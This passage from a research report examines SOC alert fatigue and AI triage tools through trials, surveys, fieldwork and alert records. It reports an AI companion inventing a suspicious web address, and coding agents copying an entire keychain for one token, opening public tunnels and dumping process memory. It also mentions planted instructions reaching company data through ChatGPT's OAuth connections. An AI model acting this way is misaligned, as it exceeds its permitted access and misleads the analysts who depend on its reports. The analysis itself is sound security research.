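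A single experiment could test these explanations by varying the share of true alerts, the time allowed and whether participants had a playbook. If only 1% of alerts were true, though, each participant would have to judge 700 alerts to see seven true ones, which would take more than four hours at the 86% group's pace.

### Letting an AI assistant choose what people read

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails which employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the company's own trial of the agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. A control group of 52 analysts worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and the emails it considered malicious came first in their queue. The remaining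 59 had their emails sorted the same way but did not know that an AI had done it.

Bono estimates that analysts with the assistant would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that their F1 score would rise by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93, if the assistant closed every email it considered harmless and analysts read only the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way. The estimates combine the analysts' answers on the emails the assistant marked malicious with the assistant's own verdicts on the others.

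The estimates also rely on the assistant's perfect score on the 93 emails. The analysts never see a harmless email in the calculation, so they can't wrongly flag one and their precision is 100%. When Bono instead assumed that the assistant caught 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right, and that a fifth of all emails were malicious, the gain in emails found per minute fell from 6.5 times to 3.1 times.

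An imperfect assistant also limits how many attacks the analysts can catch. If it closes a fifth of the malicious emails, they can catch at most the other 80%. Under that assumption, the analysts caught 70% of malicious emails on average, compared with 79% for the control group. Bono found no significant difference after adjusting for experience and concluded that the gains came without reducing protection, but the trial was probably too small to establish that.

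Bono compared the analysts who knew about the assistant with those who did not, and estimated that 83% of the 6.5-fold gain came from having fewer emails to read and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. The trial is therefore mostly a test of selective review, with an AI model selecting the emails. It supports the idea that analysts find more attacks when they read a short queue with a high share of real ones. But the selection has to be good, and the model had made no mistakes on the emails that produced the largest figures.

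### When the assistant is wrong

The assistant had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, and both verdicts came with plausible explanations. The analysts who saw the verdicts judged their whole queue, including the emails that the assistant would normally have closed. Bono had told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

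| Email and assistant's verdict | Correct answers, analysts who saw the verdict | Correct answers, control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious, judged malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly judged malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, wrongly judged harmless | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference. The analysts seem to have checked the assistant's "malicious" verdicts about as carefully as they would have checked any email, but its "not malicious" verdicts less carefully.

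Each analyst judged only one email with a false "not malicious" verdict, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the increase in missed attacks runs from 12 to 46 percentage points. The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts who saw the verdicts got this email somewhere among 19 harmless ones, after the first five emails, and the prevalence effect would lead people to miss an attack in that kind of sequence. The control group saw its emails in random order. Results from the analysts who got the sorted queue without verdicts could help separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the order, but Bono compares error rates only between the control group and those who saw the verdicts.

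Trusting the assistant was sensible under the trial's scoring, which gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Per queue, analysts who saw the assistant's verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer of the 19 ordinary harmless emails than the control group did, but missed about 0.29 more attacks. They avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra attack missed. A company that loses more from a missed attack than from 14 wasted investigations would be worse off with those results.

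Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook problems the system did not mention. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, though they help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A plausible reason for closing an alert could therefore do harm if the analyst cannot quickly verify it. If the reason is that a coding agent started certutil, for instance, the analyst should be able to see the process record that proves it.

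Bono concludes instead that analysts should not see the emails the assistant considers harmless, because they will mostly agree with it anyway. But the analysts caught 54% of the attacks that it wrongly cleared, and they would have caught none if it had closed those emails without showing them to anyone. The control group caught 83%, which suggests that a company whose AI system closes alerts alone could give analysts a random sample of the closed alerts with the verdicts hidden. For alerts that an analyst has to read anyway, *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they must decide before seeing it.

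There is some evidence from real work that analysts do overrule an assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafted verdicts in a working SOC. The companion and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and in all seven the companion had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the companion. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless service that looks up internet addresses, and the companion mistook reference material in the alert for evidence of an infection.

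The paper takes the analysts' corrections as a sign that they stayed vigilant. However, the analysts only overturned verdicts other than "benign", where Bono also found analysts to be careful. The companion may never have wrongly given a "benign" verdict, or the analysts may have accepted its mistakes, and counting disagreements can't show which.

SOC staff who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Many were still willing to adopt the tools because of competitive pressure. The paper proposes comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI help, while varying the explanations and confidence levels they see.

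### Measuring fatigue in a single session

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tried to measure fatigue directly in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The study's 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, some by hand and others with an AI product from the company Dropzone AI. One alert concerned a publicly accessible Amazon storage bucket, and the other concerned failed logins to Microsoft's Entra identity service. Participants who used the product finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other.

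Participants who used the product were also more accurate. In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of those with the product correctly judged whether the storage alert required further action, compared with 68% of those without it. For the login alert, the shares were 85% and 63%. The association describes users as "22–29% more accurate", but these are differences in percentage points.

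CSA bases its claim about fatigue on how thorough the investigations were, scoring each one against seven steps that experts considered necessary. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness score fell by 29% for people working by hand and by 16% for those using the product. CSA interprets the difference as resistance to fatigue. But the two alerts were different tasks, so the second may have been harder to document fully. If participants investigated the storage alert first, as the order in which CSA lists the alerts suggests, accuracy fell more among people using the product (12 points) than among those working by hand (5 points).

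CSA also found that people working by hand wrote 27% less about their investigative steps on the second alert, while users of the product wrote 7% more. People may have written less because they were tired or because they had learned what the form required. Longer notes are easy to produce when an AI system has already written up the investigation. Dropzone AI uses the study to market its product and says the study showed no loss of quality over time, although CSA reported the 16% fall in completeness. The study is reasonable evidence that the product helped with these two alerts, but very little evidence about fatigue.

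Layman and Roden's experiment has a similar limitation. Participants made decisions faster as the session went on, but they could have been learning or tiring. The group with more false alerts reported no more effort or frustration than the other group. Participants also had to answer every alert before they finished, so the experiment could not show the skipped reviews that are part of alert fatigue in a SOC. An hour of reviewing unfamiliar alerts is also unlikely to reproduce the effects of closing the same alerts for months.

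Short experiments can still show that some of what SOCs call fatigue does not need months to develop. Sawyer and Hancock's participants missed more attacks within 300 emails when attacks were rare. Layman and Roden cite studies in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that proportion of alarms. They adjusted their responses to how reliable they expected the alarm to be, without first being worn down by it. An analyst who returns rested from a holiday will still expect the next certutil alert from a coding agent to be harmless. Removing harmless alerts from the queue could change that expectation, while shorter shifts would do little to change it.

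A SOC could measure the slower effects by randomly assigning analysts to broad or narrow alerting for several months and inserting simulated attacks into their queues. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of attacks recognised would require roughly 290 simulated attacks in each group, even if every response were independent. The simulated attacks could also hide the effect by making attacks less rare. The invented company's analyst sees a harmful alert in the broad queue about once every 12 working days, so adding one simulated attack a day would make attacks about 13 times as common. Adding one every ten working days would only about double their frequency, but with 20 analysts in each group the experiment would then take 145 working days, or about seven months.

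## Interviews, surveys and fieldwork with analysts

Two interview studies of SOC staff disagree about whether false positives matter. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed ten managers and eight analysts, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The other three, two managers and one analyst, thought they were, although the paper's introduction says that nobody did. Far more interviewees complained that they did not know which devices were on their networks.

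Three years later, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors generate an overwhelming number of alerts. The researchers then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears if "false positive" can mean either a false alarm or a benign trigger. An incident responder said that most alerts are benign triggers when interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues, who conclude that these make up most of the 99%. An analyst who sees mostly benign triggers could truthfully tell one interviewer that the tools make few mistakes and another that nearly every alert wastes time.

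The two studies also addressed different questions. Kokulu and colleagues wanted to know whether false positives were a problem, while the later survey was about how often they occur. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed adjusted rules by hand when false positives appeared, and one manager thought the team did this well. People who have a routine for handling frequent false positives may not consider them a major issue. However, another manager could eliminate every false positive only by missing some real attacks.

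Only 5 of the 18 people in the earlier study worked for outsourced SOCs, which monitor other companies' systems for a fee, whereas 5 of the 7 SOCs in the later study were outsourced. Analysts at these outsourced SOCs often know little about a customer's business, and some said they report doubtful alerts because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine.

Some of the disagreement remains. The survey defined a false positive as an alert when no security event had taken place, which should exclude many benign triggers, yet 14 of 20 people still called false positives frequent. It can also be hard to tell a false positive from a benign trigger. One interviewee's customer sells a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the database command for deleting a table, so every sale sets off an alert for a database attack. The rule matches the text it was written to match, but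 nobody has sent a database command. The SOC can't turn the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks.

Neither study counted alerts, so the claim that most are benign triggers rests on what interviewees remembered. Alert records provide a better test.

### Five properties of a useful alert

Alahmadi and colleagues used the interviews to derive five properties that would help analysts judge an alert quickly. The table applies them to the invented case of a coding agent that downloads a Python installer with certutil.

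| Property | What it requires | In the certutil case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Rules that target specific behaviour, and separate counts of false alarms and benign triggers | The SOC records a benign trigger, so nobody tries to repair a working rule |
| Explainable | A reason for the alert that an analyst can check | The analyst sees the full command and the pattern it matched |
| Analytical | Help with the follow-up questions an experienced analyst would ask | The analyst can see whether the installer ran and what it did next |
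| Contextual | Facts about the network and the business | The alert names the coding agent that started certutil and the task it was doing |
| Transferable | Detection that adapts to each organisation | A company whose agents often install software can adjust the rule without changing it for everyone |

Context seems to matter most for AI agents. One interviewee's team investigated a surge in unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. The networking team, which sat next to them, hadn't heard about it either. A company that introduces a coding agent without telling its SOC can expect the same wasted work.

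Alahmadi and colleagues did not test whether alerts with these properties lead to faster or better decisions. They also addressed their advice mainly to makers of machine-learning tools, although only two of their 20 survey respondents used such tools.

### Correct verdicts with poor explanations

An analyst may dismiss an alert correctly without knowing what caused it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, asked 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC to judge six cases from the SOC's own records and explain each verdict in writing. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. The researchers scored four of the cases as false alarms and two as real.

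The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. In the 24 decisions on the two real cases, they gave four wrong verdicts and left one blank.

The score also depends on a doubtful case, in which a Windows connectivity check produced 31,518 events. Moosmann and colleagues scored it as a false alarm, but in a footnote they write that the machine should never have sent this traffic and call it a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%.

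Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts (37%) came with a correct explanation. The paper's abstract gives 39% because it leaves out three verdicts that had no explanation. Results varied widely between cases. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained why, using the company's list of its own machines. Eleven correctly dismissed alerts about a developer's outgoing connections, but only one gave the reason, a firewall rule that allowed this traffic. Some analysts said they had gone by what felt normal.

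For selective monitoring, an analyst's reason for dismissing an alert matters as much as the decision to dismiss it. An analyst who knows about the firewall rule can limit an exception to the connections that the rule allows. Without that detail, an analyst who knows only that "developers do this" may exempt every developer's account, including any used by an agent or intruder.

The researchers rejected explanations that repeated the alert's name or said only that security software had recognised a malicious tool, because these would not help another analyst. Some participants may have understood more than they wrote, especially as they had about five minutes per case and most found that too short. Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of machines. This suggests that recording more would not have helped unless the alert also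 included the relevant facts.

The percentages come from 12 people in one SOC, so they are a poor guide to other workplaces. Hilti, a construction tool maker, paid for part of the research.

### An AI companion in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an attempt to put those facts in front of analysts automatically. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts in a university SOC during 14 months of fieldwork. They noticed that copying values between systems took up much of a shift, while judgment took little time.

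They built a companion language model agent to do the copying. It reads a ticket, looks up outside addresses, searches the SIEM, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a closing report. It runs on the university's own hardware and can read data but not change anything. The analyst edits the draft and makes the decision. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it. Six of them ran 108 tickets through it, though three accounted for 100 of those.

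The companion and the analyst reached the same verdict on 72 tickets. On another 29, only one of them was uncertain. They directly contradicted each other on the remaining seven, which the previous section describes. In five of these, they differed over how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a rule had matched an attack pattern.

The companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, mostly because it lacked local knowledge. Analysts closed 26 of them as benign, and 15 of those involved Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a service on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up these tunnels, but the companion had no tool for finding that out.

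When analysts changed the companion's conclusions, they almost always chose to do less. They deleted its recommended action from 34 reports and never added one. They gave a more serious verdict than the companion on only two tickets. This could reflect good local knowledge or a habit of dismissing familiar alerts, and nobody checked the verdicts independently. The developer's Mac that Elastic's analysts investigated also had a tunnel, which a coding agent had opened for reasons the analysts could not establish. An analyst used to closing tunnel alerts might well have closed an alert about that one.

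Analysts used the companion for only three tickets in the first four weeks because they did not trust its written account of what it had looked up. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of each source, and in the last four weeks analysts used the companion for 48% of the SOC's tickets.

A screenshot proves that a lookup took place, but the lookup may be irrelevant. In its one clear error among the seven conflicts, the companion looked up a malware sample unrelated to the computer under investigation, and a screenshot of the result would still have been genuine. On another ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered by asking where it came from. Analysts sent such follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

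In a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, covered in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, two-thirds said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year. That figure includes only respondents who noticed the errors.

The companion probably saved time, but the evidence is weak. The table compares the three main users' median times with their estimates, made beforehand, of how long the work would take by hand.

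| Analyst | Tickets | Median with companion | Own estimate by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The measured times include interruptions, which makes the companion look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked the easy ones. All three analysts said it saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%. One analyst used the time to study tickets in more depth instead of doing "boring procedural tasks", and later reported never working without the companion. The study did not measure whether the companion made analysts less tired or more accurate.

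### What the large surveys measured

Surveys reach far more SOCs than fieldwork can. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, runs a well-known survey every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) and *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) report the two latest rounds. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) covers a survey that the research firm ViB conducted for the security company Prophet Security.

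| Survey | Who answered | Share of alerts left uninvestigated | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS 2025 | People in 57 countries; 329 answered the staffing question | No figure | Elastic sponsored the report |
| SANS 2026 | 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 security leaders | No figure | Horizon3.ai, a security company, distributes this edition |
| Prophet Security 2026 | 250 IT and security professionals | Mean 28%, median 22% | Prophet Security sells AI that investigates alerts |

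Not all of these people review alerts for a living. In the SANS (2026) survey, SOC analysts were the largest group but made up only 86 of the 444 respondents.

The 2026 SANS report asked security leaders to name the single biggest barrier to using their SOC fully. One possible answer was "Too many alerts that we can't look into", which the survey explained as a lack of correlation between alerts. This is the closest the report comes to covering unread alerts, but the question can't show how many there are, because a leader whose team ignores half its alerts might still choose another answer, such as a shortage of skilled staff.

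Other publications nevertheless credit SANS with such a figure. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites the 2025 survey for the claim that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts. The abstract also says, without a source, that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated "in many organizations". SANS's own summary of the paper attributes both figures to the 2025 survey and omits "in many organizations". The 2025 report contains neither figure. The company TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for using AI in SOCs.

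Prophet Security's survey covers alerts that organisations leave uninvestigated because they lack time or resources. Its average gives each organisation equal weight, so it is a poor guide to the share of all alerts that nobody investigates. Suppose one SOC gets 50 alerts a day and leaves 10% of them uninvestigated, while another gets 5,000 and leaves half. The average across the two organisations is 30%, but almost 50% of all the alerts go uninvestigated. Averages also hide wide variation. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents leave at least 30% of their alerts uninvestigated.

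"Investigate" also means very different things in different surveys. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a study in which the average organisation had seven people to deal with 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them, or about 1,600. If all seven people worked eight hours and did nothing else, each investigation would get about two minutes. Prophet Security's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that rate the same seven people could complete about 45 a day, so an alert that one survey counts as investigated may have received only a glance.

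"Alerts per day" is also hard to compare, because the number depends on where someone counts them. Experts who helped Alahmadi and colleagues plan their survey distinguished the alerts that individual tools produce from the alarms that a SIEM creates by combining them. Suppose a coding agent tries ten times to download a file, and the endpoint software blocks each attempt and raises ten alerts. The SIEM may combine them into one alarm, and an automated triage system may suppress that alarm before an analyst sees it. Three people at the same company could then give three different correct counts: ten, one and zero.

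This may explain some of the wide range in reported volumes. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day and some received more than 100,000. In Prophet Security's survey, 74% received more than 50 and just over a quarter more than 500. The organisations also differ in size, so the figures can't show whether alert volumes rose or fell between 2022 and 2026. A useful survey would record how many alerts reached a person's queue in a given week and how many of those nobody opened.

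### Burnout, turnover and skipped alerts

Self-reports are good evidence that analysts find the work burdensome, but much weaker evidence that alerts cause burnout or make people leave. When Kokulu and colleagues asked about any other problems, one manager named burnout, and another described analysts who lacked motivation and constantly needed something new because the tasks were so repetitive. The first manager recommended time off to people who had worked six or seven weeks straight, so the long hours could have contributed to burnout as much as the alerts did.

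Alahmadi and colleagues use the term "alarm burnout" for exhaustion caused by false positives, but they did not measure exhaustion. They contrast it with Sundaramurthy and colleagues' earlier model of SOC burnout, which focuses on management problems such as how SOCs assess their analysts. False positives and management problems can reinforce each other. If a SOC judges analysts by how many tickets they close, a long queue of harmless alerts pressures them to close each one quickly.

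The SANS surveys have more on staff retention, but they do not connect it to alerts. Crowley reports that 62% of SOC professionals in 2025 thought their organisation was not doing enough to keep its best people. But SANS asked how the organisation handled "human capital", and the 62% appears to combine three critical answers about hiring and retention. In 2026, 32% of practitioners said that management paid close attention to these needs, compared with 59% of security leaders. SANS surveyed the two groups separately, so some of the gap may come from differences between their employers.

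Neither round gives a turnover rate. The most common length of employment in the 2025 survey was three to five years, chosen by 31% of respondents, and only 4% chose ten years or more. A growing SOC with many recent recruits could produce similar numbers even if few people left. People who have left the profession are also unlikely to answer a survey of SOC staff, although they would know most about why analysts leave.

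In 2026, respondents rated meaningful work (26%) and career progression (24%) as the most effective ways to keep staff, ahead of training (16%) and money (14%). Closing the same harmless alert every day therefore probably makes people more likely to leave. A researcher could test this by comparing departures at similar SOCs before and after some of them cut alert volumes.

Surveys are more informative about how SOCs cope. Davison reports that 40% of Prophet Security's respondents said their organisation had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because it could not investigate the resulting alerts. This suggests that some SOCs already narrow their monitoring under pressure, perhaps without working out what they will miss. But the 40% includes organisations that only considered disabling rules, so the share that lost coverage could be much smaller.

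Sixty percent also said that an alert nobody investigated had later turned out to be part of a serious incident. A single case in several years would be enough to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show how dangerous a typical uninvestigated alert is. It also leaves out alerts from attacks that nobody noticed, because respondents couldn't have known about them.

A SOC can check for skipped alerts without asking anyone, which is unusual among these problems. A ticketing system may record when an analyst opened an alert, what they looked at and when they closed it. Such records would show whether analysts skip more alerts late in a shift or after a run of harmless ones. The SOC would still need to ask analysts why, because someone who closes a certutil alert in three seconds may be exhausted or may have recognised the coding agent's name.

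## What alert records from working systems show

Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues recalled most of their alerts as benign triggers, and records from one SOC partly confirm this. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They sorted 14.4 million of these by cause and found that at least 49% were benign triggers, while only 0.01% came from successful attacks.

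Those alerts date from 2018 to 2022, before AI agents were common at work. Newer records come from a company that sells automated triage and from Anthropic, which has published figures on Claude Code and on its own staff's agents.

### Nine analysts and 25,000 alerts a day

The research centre had more than 17,000 active users and a SOC of nine people. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, produced the alerts using rules the SOC had customised. It averaged almost 135,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and almost 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. Better rules probably explain part of the fall. The earlier figure also includes a wave of scans from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

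In the later period, a router automatically blocked the source of any alert that matched a high-confidence pattern. It handled 45% of alerts, which still left 13,764 a day for people to review. At the invented company's assumed rate of 12 alerts an hour per analyst, nine analysts who did nothing else for eight hours would read 864 of them, or about 6%.

The true number of alerts was higher, because Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from endpoint software. Zeek also grouped some alerts. If an attacker scanned 200 machines, Zeek wrote one alert without listing them. When the researchers restored those lists, the 14.4 million alerts from the later period became 49.5 million. Grouping shortened the queue, but investigators could identify the unlisted machines only from the connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

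The table shows why the alerts of the later period fired.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence of a harmless cause, so 49% is a minimum. If every unknown alert were also harmless, the share would be 73%. One lead analyst reported a much higher figure, 99% false positives, to Alahmadi and colleagues, but may also have been counting failed attacks. If failed attacks were included here, the share would be over 99.9%.

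The share of benign triggers also depends on how they are defined. About 2.6 million of them were notices that Zeek had failed to write a log, which hardly count as security events. Without these and other purely informational alerts, benign triggers would make up about 30% of the total. Another 2.7 million came from outside companies that the centre had hired to test its defences. Of these, 92% concerned a single software flaw, Log4j, in early 2022, so one planned round of testing produced about a sixth of all the alerts in 20 months.

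Even with two SOC analysts helping, the researchers had trouble establishing harmless causes for alerts. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking. Another 384 addresses inside the centre had set off scanning alerts, and some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments had never properly explained to the SOC.

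### High volume without full coverage

Three successful attacks produced the 1,114 alerts, and one of them accounted for 1,101. The other two produced 13, or about one in every 1.1 million of all alerts. The 0.01% figure therefore depends almost entirely on how many alerts one attack triggered, and is a poor guide to how common attacks are.

That attacker got into a database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, through an account with no password. The break-in set off no alert. Two minutes later the attacker began scanning other machines from the server, which set off the first alerts. An analyst noticed the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, about three and a half hours after the first alert. Over the previous month, scans of the centre from the attacker's address had set off five alerts on five different days, but these had not stood out.

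Counting alerts per machine would have drawn attention to this server, which set off 1,100 in four hours when the average machine set off 0.14. The count would not have helped with another of the three attacks, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency and set off one alert. Yang and colleagues also scored machines by how rare their combination of alerts was, and all three attacked machines scored unusually high. Three attacks are too few to show that such a score would work in daily use.

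The SOC knew of 11 successful attacks over the period. Zeek's alerts revealed seven of them. Users noticed two of the other four, and the SOC learned of the remaining two from other sources, such as a mailing list for network administrators. In all four, the attacker had taken over a real user's account and then did little that looked unusual on the network, such as stealing a few credentials or sending a small number of phishing emails. Zeek raised 134,847 alerts on the day of the phishing attack, but none concerned the attack.

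Before the SOC introduced automatic blocking, it received about five times as many alerts, and Zeek detected four of the eight attacks. Afterwards, it detected all three attacks. Eleven attacks are too few to show that detection improved, but nothing here suggests that the extra alerts improved coverage. A specific rule did help. After one of the undetected attackers mined cryptocurrency on the centre's servers, the SOC wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught the internal account with its single alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts in total.

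Zeek's detection rate may be lower than 7 in 11, because the records can't include attacks that nobody discovered. Endpoint software might have recorded some of what Zeek missed, though. The centre also runs an unusually open network, where researchers log in from all over the world, so a private company could get different results. But the missed attacks resemble an agent misusing its access, because both involve a valid account taking actions it has permission to take, which a network monitor is unlikely to flag.

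Even after the SOC found an attack, investigating it could take months. In the centre's longer record of attacks since 2002, the SOC discovered 66% of those with known dates on the day they began. Investigations took 53 calendar days on average and up to 253, including time spent waiting. In the database case, the SOC needed more than a month to obtain a copy of the server for forensic work.

### The first counts of AI-related alerts

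Intezer, which sells automated triage, sees alerts from many organisations. Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million of them in 2026 and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) came from AI tools or otherwise concerned AI. At that rate, a SOC with 4,330 alerts a day, the average in the study TechSpective covered, would get about 19 AI-related alerts a day. Agents had therefore added little to the total so far, and most of the overload that analysts described in surveys must have other causes.

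Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three groups:

- About 94.1%, or 68,700 alerts, were noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a rule.
- About 5.8%, or 4,200, were exposures, where nobody had broken in but someone had used an AI tool unsafely.
- About 0.02%, or 15, were real attacks.

The confirmed attacks were mainly phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait. One referred to a supposed contract with Anthropic to make a large payment request look legitimate, and another invited people to an "OpenAI Partner Summit". None of the attacks came from an organisation's own agent. A SOC that ignored its coding agents' activity could still have caught all of them, but it would have missed the exposures.

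### Why old rules fire on coding agents

Detection rules target behaviour that is common among attackers and rare among ordinary users. Coding agents have made much of that behaviour ordinary. They start command shells, download software, read stored credentials and open network connections, and older rules can't distinguish these actions by purpose.

The installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off alerts named "Ransomware Operations detected" and "Encoded PowerShell Download and Run" at several companies, although its digital signature showed that it was genuine. The user starts a setup program, which starts an updater from a temporary folder. The updater then runs another program that replaces it. Many ordinary applications install themselves this way. Fishbein does not say which steps matched the ransomware rule, but malware also often unpacks itself into temporary folders and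 starts a chain of programs, so a rule based only on that sequence could easily mistake an installer for malware.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex set off an alert for a possible reverse shell, a program that connects a victim's machine to an attacker and runs the commands the attacker sends. Codex had started PowerShell, a Windows command shell, which looked for a free network port, launched a Python script from the developer's project and saved its output to log files. The rule was triggered because PowerShell opened a connection and started other programs. But the only address involved was 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so nothing outside the machine could have sent commands.

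A rule's severity rating is no better a guide. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" AI-related alerts. The rule treats the use of Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, as a sign that an attacker is moving tools between machines. In this case, a developer's coding agent had used the program to set up a working environment. A SOC that reads critical alerts first would have spent most of its effort on this harmless activity.

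For all but one of the rules that fired most often on AI activity, between 77% and 99% of alerts were benign. The exception, at 37%, was a rule for ClickFix, a trick in which attackers persuade people to paste a malicious command into their own computer. The rule was firing on coding agents that developers had started with permission prompts turned off, which is a real exposure but a different one from ClickFix. Switching the rule off because it never catches ClickFix would remove one of the few alerts that reveal this practice.

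### The exposures among the alerts

The main exposure Fishbein found was developers turning off permission prompts. With prompts off, the agent runs commands without asking, including any that come from malicious code in a project it has been told to run. The developer was doing legitimate work in every case Fishbein checked, but Fishbein points to a publicly documented software supply chain attack that relied on this setting.

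Some agents opened paths into the company. One AI code editor used the user's credentials to open a public tunnel with ngrok. Others exposed secrets, such as the agent that copied a whole macOS keychain to get one token. The code editor Cursor dumped the memory of a Windows process, apparently while trying to fix a bug. Attackers also dump memory to steal passwords, which can be stored there unencrypted.

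At several organisations, employees who write no code had connected ChatGPT to their work accounts through OAuth, a system that lets someone give an outside application access to an account without sharing the password. Most of these grants were harmless, but an attacker who took over an employee's ChatGPT account, or planted instructions in something ChatGPT read, might be able to reach company data through the connection. Endpoint software detects almost none of this activity because the data moves between two online services.

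The 5.8% can include only exposures that set off an alert, so it leaves out excessive access that an agent has never used.

### How far to trust Intezer's figures

Intezer has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that closes alerts automatically, and a study in which 94% of alerts are noise makes that product look useful. Intezer also labelled the alerts itself and reports no independent check of the labels.

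The line between noise and exposure is also unclear. Fishbein counts an agent running without permission prompts as an exposure, but also describes such agents as the largest single source of false positives. Both can be true, because an alert may be wrong about the attack but still concern an unsafe agent. A stricter reviewer might move many alerts from noise to exposure, and if 6% of the noise changed category, the number of exposures would almost double.

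The growth figures are not all consistent. Fishbein reports that the number of AI-related alerts rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, and gives the same percentage for the rise in their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts stayed level, which is surprising because Intezer was adding customers during the study. Fishbein also describes an 18-fold rise in six months, which implies a similar monthly rate but includes time outside February to June, the period when reporting was stable across regions. Fishbein's final remark that the volume is "doubling and tripling month over month" would mean at least a 16-fold rise from February to June. AI-related alerts were clearly growing fast, but without figures per customer it isn't clear how fast they grew at any one company.

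Intezer's platform automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, or about 59,600, without anyone seeing them. It escalated 5.4% to an analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. The biggest gap in the data is that Fishbein does not report how many of the 4,200 exposures were among the closed alerts. The published percentages are consistent with any number from none to all of them. However, at least about 300 exposures were not escalated, because exposures made up a slightly larger share of alerts than escalations did.

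The platform's verdicts differed from the study's labels in other ways. It judged only 79.8% of the alerts benign, so it must have closed at least 1,400 alerts that it considered suspicious or malicious. It also gave one of those two verdicts to at least 10,000 alerts that the study classed as noise. Some of these differences may reflect sensible rules, such as closing duplicates. Intezer could settle this by publishing a table of verdicts and responses for each of the three groups.

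### Developers approve almost every permission prompt

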